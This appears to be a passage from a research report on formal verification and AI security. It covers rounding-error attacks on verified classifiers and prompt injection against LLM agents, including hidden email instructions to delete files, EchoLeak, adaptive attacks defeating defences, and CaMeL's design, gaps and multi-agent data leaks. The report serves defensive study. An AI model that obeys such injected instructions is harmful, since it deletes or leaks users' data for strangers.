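The figures for the two years aren't comparable because they use different measures of change. The true figure for the third row may be as high as 72.6%, because the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the pictures. Even so, to get a guarantee against brightness changes of less than 1%, a user has to accept a classifier that is often wrong.

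### Defeat by rounding

The mathematics behind these proofs usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round the result of each calculation. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used this difference to defeat small image classifiers that a verifier called MIPVerify had approved. Their attack had three steps:

1. They darkened a picture until the verifier could only just prove that the classifier's answer was safe.
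2. They had the verifier find the permitted variation of that picture that came closest to changing the answer.
3. They made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixel values, until rounding errors tipped the real network into the wrong class.

The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases, which covered 64 pictures and five ways of running the network. Every successful picture was within the permitted limits. In 18 cases the picture from the second step already fooled the network, so the third step wasn't needed. The results depended heavily on how the software did its arithmetic. One fast method for graphics cards failed on 25 of 32 colour pictures, and another on only 6.

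This was an assumption failure, because the proof depended on the verifier's arithmetic matching the network's. Katz and colleagues had already acknowledged that rounding left their own results without a full guarantee. An attacker who must start from an ordinary photograph would rarely find one so close to the edge, but Jia and Rinard assumed an attacker who could submit any picture.

A verifier can leave a margin for rounding errors, for example by checking changes of up to 0.1 and promising safety only up to 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard say nobody has shown that such a margin is wide enough. Someone who supplies the network can also design it to magnify rounding errors, and Jia and Rinard built one that fooled a second verifier this way. A sounder fix is to round every bound in the cautious direction. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, does this when it runs on an ordinary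 processor. Another is to restrict the network to coarse steps, so that both sides calculate exactly the same numbers.

### Whether attackers make small changes

Gilmer and colleagues raise a broader objection that would apply even if every proof were perfect. They looked for a real system whose attackers would have to make changes that nobody could notice, and found no convincing example. Knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it subtly to fool a self-driving car, which is the attack researchers often mention. People who stream stolen boxing matches crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers don't mind. Spammers design their images from scratch, so they have no original to stay close to.

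An attacker who is free to choose the picture may not need to alter it. The CIFAR-10 classifier with 66.04% certified accuracy gets about one in six unaltered test pictures wrong, so the attacker can keep trying different pictures until one is misclassified. Training a classifier to resist small changes often makes it less accurate on ordinary pictures, which helps this attacker.

Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known classifier of handwritten digits that nobody had broken within its stated limits. When they changed only the background and left the digit readable, it got every picture wrong. Drawing a random line across the picture also made it fail, typically within six tries.

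*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) treats attacks like these as useful research but not as breaks of the defence, because it never claimed to stop them. In this report's terms, they are out of scope. But when so many easy attacks are out of scope, the promise is probably too narrow. A lecture overview of the field, *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), says that real attacks will not stay within the limits.

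Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of the argument. He argued that the number of errors matters less to security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Errors caused by small changes meet all three conditions. He thought designers should weigh ordinary errors against errors under attack according to how often they expect attackers. In one comparison, a hardened classifier was worth its extra mistakes only if attackers using the assumed method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

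*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends the small-change guarantee more directly. It argues that nobody can formally define when two pictures mean the same thing to a person. This argument is strong, because a proof needs an exact region of inputs, and "still looks like a stop sign" doesn't define one. Its other argument, that resistance to small changes is the foundation for resistance to other kinds of change, is harder to accept, since Gilmer and colleagues found that the best defences against small changes did not seem to carry over to other attacks.

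There is little evidence about real attackers. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) cites earlier researchers who found no concrete evidence that anyone had evaded a network intrusion detector by using its internal calculations to choose small changes, and who considered simple changes made without that information more practical. This supports Gilmer's view for intrusion detectors but is little evidence about images.

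### Closed inputs and incomplete promises

These networks do well on interfaces and precision, two items on the checklist from the lasting cases. An ACAS Xu network accepts five numbers within known ranges, and each property defines exactly which outputs are allowed. The small-change objection mostly doesn't apply, because the properties cover whole ranges of flight situations rather than only inputs close to a few examples. Retraining a network invalidates its proofs, but a computer can redo them in minutes, whereas repairing the proofs after one change to seL4 took about a person-year.

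The first question on the checklist, whether the promise is what users want, is harder to answer. An aircraft operator wants to avoid collisions, and Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' advice would prevent them. Proving that would require analysing the networks together with the movements of both aircraft.

The 2026 competition included a simpler problem of this kind, about whether a controller keeps a small drone stable. Two tools settled all 80 properties, proving 68 and refuting 12. But the problem modeled the drone with a second neural network trained to imitate its movements, so the proofs apply to a real drone only as far as the imitation is accurate.

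The gap is wider for language. Another set of problems involved small networks that screen messages to chatbots. One network recognises when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which can be treated as a point. The researchers paraphrased each sentence, drew the smallest box containing the resulting points, and asked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly. The best tools proved this for 418 boxes and found counterexamples in 662.

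Neither result is much help in predicting what users will experience. Almost no point in a box corresponds to a sentence, so a counterexample may be something that nobody could type. A user can also phrase the question in a way the researchers didn't think of, which may put it outside the box the proof covers.

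## Assistants and agents built on general-purpose models

An ACAS Xu network accepts five numbers, whereas a general-purpose language model accepts any text. Assistants built on these models answer questions, and agents can also use tools to read mail, query a database or pay a bill. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, and strangers can put instructions in it.

### Instructions hidden in an email

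Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's new mail. One message looks like a missed-delivery notice but also contains a paragraph, hidden by its formatting, that tells AI assistants to delete the user's files without telling the user. The agent may do so, even though the user has made no mistake. Lecture slides from UT Austin give this example and also describe EchoLeak, an attack in which one email was enough to make Microsoft's Copilot leak files.

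Prompt injection works because the model receives the user's request and a stranger's message as a single stream of text. Database programmers faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms, and solved it by fixing the structure of each query before inserting the user's data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that this remedy relies on a grammar that separates commands from data, which ordinary language lacks.

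Many developers have instead trained models to ignore injected instructions, or added a second model to detect them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get forbidden output. Attack success rates against most of these defences had been reported as near zero, but attackers who adapted to each defence beat most of them more than 90% of the time. The earlier figures came largely from fixed collections of attacks, so they measured protection only against those attacks.

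Florian Tramèr, a co-author of that study, says in Schmidt Sciences' *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled* that models have become better at telling instructions from data but are still far from reliable. Attackers are also more likely to succeed if they can try repeatedly. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

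### How CaMeL handles the email

Designers can instead assume that strangers will fool the model, and limit what it can do once fooled. DARPA's builders made the same assumption about the camera software on their aircraft. Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues applied the idea to agents in 2025 with a system called CaMeL.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, goes through an example in which the user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest email and remind him about tomorrow's meeting. In simplified form, the agent's plan is:

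```
mail = read_last_email()
address = find_address(mail)
send_email(address, "Reminder: we meet tomorrow")
```

CaMeL produces this plan and carries it out as follows:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but no emails or other outside data. From these it writes the plan.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software without AI, runs the plan. It fetches the email and labels it as untrusted. The privileged model never sees it.
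3. A quarantined model reads the email and looks for Bob's address. This model has no tools and may return only something in the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter labels the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy that allows mail only to trusted recipients. If it doesn't recognise the address, it can ask the user.

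Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward all the user's mail to a stranger. The plan has no forwarding step, and the quarantined model that reads the email can't add one. But the attacker can still trick that model into returning the wrong address. Willison proposed the split between two models in 2023, and CaMeL's designers found this flaw in it and added the labels and policies to fix it.

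CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on how the attacker words the instruction, so its threat model lists what the attacker can do, such as change the contents of an email, without specifying the technique.

### What the protection costs and leaves out

AgentDojo, a common test for agents, contains 97 ordinary tasks and 629 attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent, and used nearly three times as much text. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the completion rate as 67%, apparently from the first version of the CaMeL paper.

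Later tests found a larger loss of usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks. With one model, it completed the task in 32 of the 48 runs without its policies and in 18 with them. Both tests come from researchers with a competing design, and the SecureClaw team had to adapt CaMeL's software to run it. Still, the results suggest that getting CaMeL's full protection means giving up many useful tasks.

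CaMeL's designers excluded several things from the promise:

- They trust the user's request. Tallam and Miller object that an attacker can trick a user into pasting in a malicious one.
- They don't check the text that the agent shows its user. A summary can repeat a lie from an email, or tell the user to forward a confidential file.
- They don't close every side channel. If a plan fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the page's owner can count the visits.
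- They don't protect a user who tells the agent to do whatever a document says, if an attacker has changed the document.

Users also have to keep the policies up to date and approve unusual actions. The designers acknowledge that people who see too many requests may start approving everything. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) simulated an agent whose only protection was a human reviewer. An attacker who kept asking always got a severe action approved, even though the reviewer initially caught 90% of bad requests. They assumed those error rates instead of measuring them, but any steady chance of a mistake makes a wrongful approval more likely as requests accumulate.

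### Stronger guarantees and new gaps

Garby and colleagues found mistakes in CaMeL's labelling. Suppose a plan starts with two switches on. If a customer's bank balance is high, the plan turns the first switch off. If the first switch is still on, it turns the second off. If the second switch is still on, it sends an email. When the balance is high, the plan never touches the second switch, so CaMeL doesn't label that switch as secret and allows the email. Whoever receives it learns that the balance is high. A privileged model that sees only the user's request is unlikely to write such an odd plan, so this is more a gap in the guarantee than a practical attack.

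To rule out such mistakes, they designed a small programming language for agents, wrote its interpreter in Lean and proved roughly this:

*If two runs differ only in their secret data, each public result is equally likely in both.*

The theorem does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a run finishes. Under a similar result, untrusted data cannot influence protected actions unless the plan contains an explicit command to trust it. Some tasks, such as paying a bill stored in a file, need that command.

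Their agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with the same model, twice as many as CaMeL with its policies on. Across three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. Both times, the user had told the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labeling the file as untrusted doesn't show whether the bill is genuine or forged. CaMeL excludes the same case.

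CaMeL trusts its user, which makes it vulnerable when the "user" is another agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies set. One read job applications from a database, one coordinated the work, and one sent messages. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the database. The coordinator correctly treated the applications as untrusted, but it included a summary of them in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

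This was an assumption failure because part of the trusted request came from a stranger. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed it by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels, though the agents completed fewer tasks.

Agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen are harder to restrict. A command to send an email has a clear meaning, but a click at a given position might log in, delete a file or open a malicious site. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model write a plan for every situation it expected to meet. These plans used about 41 tool calls on average, compared with 5 in AgentDojo, and agents using them kept at most 57% of the leading models' performance.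 An attacker couldn't add a step but could influence which planned step the agent took, for example by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice to get the agent to click on it.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks the whole plan before the agent does anything. It can reject a plan that might disconnect a computer without the security team's prior approval, and ask the model to write another. This avoids stopping halfway through a task, but some policies depend on values known only when the plan runs, so CaMeL still has to check those policies later.

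The quality of the checks also matters. Aljumaily and colleagues tested three checks against 33 disguised versions of forbidden actions. A simple check of each action's details let through 18, and a more careful one let through 6. The third, which allowed only what the user's task required, let through 1. When they simulated a model that always obeyed the attacker, the third check prevented every severe action. The attacker still achieved something in 23% of cases, by putting false statements into a permitted report or a malicious link into a permitted email.

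Most of these designs have faced only fixed collections of attacks. The defences that Nasr and colleagues defeated had earned their good reputations on the same kind of test. Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent, which checks each tool call against a list of permissions. Progent had cut the success rate of ordinary attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack did no better, at 2.6%. But they used one small model and one handwritten attack, so this was not a severe test.

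### A proven boundary around the model

Another option is to run the whole model behind a verified barrier. Amazon's Nitro Isolation Engine separates the virtual machines of different cloud customers, much as seL4 separates partitions. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, claims to have proved that the engine has no memory errors, enforces isolation without logical errors and allows no unauthorised flow of information between machines. *Nitro Isolation Engine*, the team's 2025 announcement, reports about 260,000 lines of models and proofs, and the 2026 slides report 330,000 lines of proof. AWS has made the engine available on all its Graviton5 machines. A company that runs a language model there has good reason to believe the model can't break into another customer's machine. But the model must send out text to be useful, and the proofs don't cover how that text affects people, just as a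 data diode doesn't stop harmful data travelling in the permitted direction.

### Why "be helpful and cause no harm" is not a specification

A theorem about a small network says that every input in region *X* gives an output in region *Y*. For an assistant, *X* would be every possible conversation and *Y* every harmless reply. Nobody can write down *Y*, because the same reply can be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads it. "She gets home at six" is useful to a delivery driver and to a stalker. A specification would therefore have to say something like:

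*For every conversation x and every situation w in which it could occur, the effects of reply N(x) in situation w are acceptable.*

To use this, someone would have to describe the possible situations, calculate the effects and define "acceptable". The assistant also has access only to the conversation, so two users in very different situations can send it identical words.

Exact rules about the text an assistant produces are easier to enforce but don't account for its meaning. A filter can guarantee that an assistant never prints a certain password, but the assistant could still spell it backwards. Requiring the assistant to refuse every request would prevent harmful answers but make it useless, and a refusal can itself do harm in an emergency.

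Even a good specification would need new proofs whenever developers retrained the model, and verifiers already struggle with transformers far smaller than any chatbot.

Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour has fundamental limits as well as practical ones. One argument is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking its own meaning are NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. That alone doesn't settle the matter, because verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and verifiers still handle the ACAS Xu networks. The lack of an agreed definition of harm is a more serious obstacle, because faster computers won't supply one.

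### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a way to supply the missing pieces. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects the world.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

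For an AI that controls a power grid, the specification might be:

*Pr[blackout with the AI acting] ≤ Pr[blackout if it does nothing] + ε.*

The world model would supply both probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that once AI systems are risky or capable enough, their developers should have to provide such evidence, as the makers of other safety-critical systems do.

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a 2024 post by Dickson, objects mainly to the world model. Physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything like complete sets of symbolic rules, and even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to prove strong guarantees about the real world. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says one proposal would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The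 speaker likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of general-purpose AI, partly because software built this way couldn't compete with such AI.

A supporter of verified AI, apparently the researcher Steve Omohundro, argued in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that nobody needs to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design systems to be verifiable. He also expected that by 2026 AI would prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD. The proofs that AI has since written in Lean support that prediction. But better theorem proving doesn't remove Dickson's objection, which was about describing the world. Another commenter, who strongly favours programs that carry their own proofs, still called the proposals "wildly unrealistic".

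Supporters also answer that a world model doesn't have to be complete. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's plan for a British research programme, proposes models that represent uncertainty and monitors that compare them with what happens. If an AI controller's surroundings stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller can take over. This is a good answer for a power grid, which has sensors and can have a safe fallback, but it is less useful for an assistant, which may never learn that someone followed its bad advice.

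### The British programme changes course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024, with Dalrymple as its director. The agency hoped to show that advanced AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries, and to build agreement that powerful AI should reach the world only through a "gatekeeper" that checks those guarantees.

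The programme has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled a project to develop specialised AI because, according to a November interview (ARIA, 2025), it expected general models to gain most of the necessary skills soon anyway. It moved £18 million to mathematical tools. ARIA then cancelled the second phase of its work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, wrote in May 2026 that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has £59 million in total, and Dalrymple remains as an adviser.

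ARIA is also spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove that production software and hardware are secure. Some of the work is on containing AI agents, and some is on code used by millions of Android devices. Ammann cites DARPA's drone and helicopter trials as a precedent, and Kathleen Fisher, who helped run those trials, now heads ARIA. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

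ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement, not to a failed attempt to model the world, so they don't show that Dickson was right. But they leave the original claim about physical systems largely untested, while the programme concentrates on software, where verification has its best record. Ammann also expects that as AI takes over more of the proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to examine.

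### The checklist for agents and assistants

The questions drawn from systems whose threat models held up have quite different answers for a restricted agent, such as CaMeL or one of its successors, than for an open-ended assistant.

| Question | Restricted agent | Open-ended assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What must never happen? | An action outside the plan or against a policy | Harm, without an exact definition |
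| What can attackers send? | Any outside data, but it can't rewrite the plan | Any conversation |
| Does the promise cover every method? | Yes, for the actions it covers | No |
| Has anyone analysed every sequence of inputs? | Yes for Garby and colleagues' language, no for CaMeL | No, only samples |
| Is there a computer-checked proof? | For Garby and colleagues' interpreter | None of harmlessness |
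| What does safety depend on? | An honest request, correct labels and good policies | Good behaviour in situations that developers never tested |
| When does the evidence need renewing? | When tools, policies or the interpreter change | After every retraining |
| What would more safety cost? | Fewer completed tasks | More refusals |
| Who has attacked it? | Mostly researchers with fixed sets of attacks | Researchers and the public |
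| What counts as a break? | A forbidden action | Often a matter of judgement |

The restricted agent does well on the questions about interfaces and methods. Its guarantee also holds if the model changes, because the interpreter enforces the same policies whichever model writes the plan. Adding a tool is more of a problem because the tool, like a new command on a bank's security module, may combine with existing ones in ways that nobody has checked.

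It does worse on assumptions, because someone has to label every source of data correctly. Narisetty and colleagues note that FIDES, a similar design, treats data as trusted if its owner forgets the label. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but the agent would then refuse more legitimate work. The promise is also narrower than what users want. Someone who asks for a summary of a contract wants the summary to be accurate, and no policy on tool calls can ensure that.

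A general-purpose assistant has no exact statement of what it must never do, so nobody can prove that it never will or say in advance what would count as a break. Developers can still test the assistant and measure how often testers judge its answers harmful. But if one conversation in a million fails, a billion conversations will produce about a thousand failures, and an attacker can keep trying until one failure is useful.
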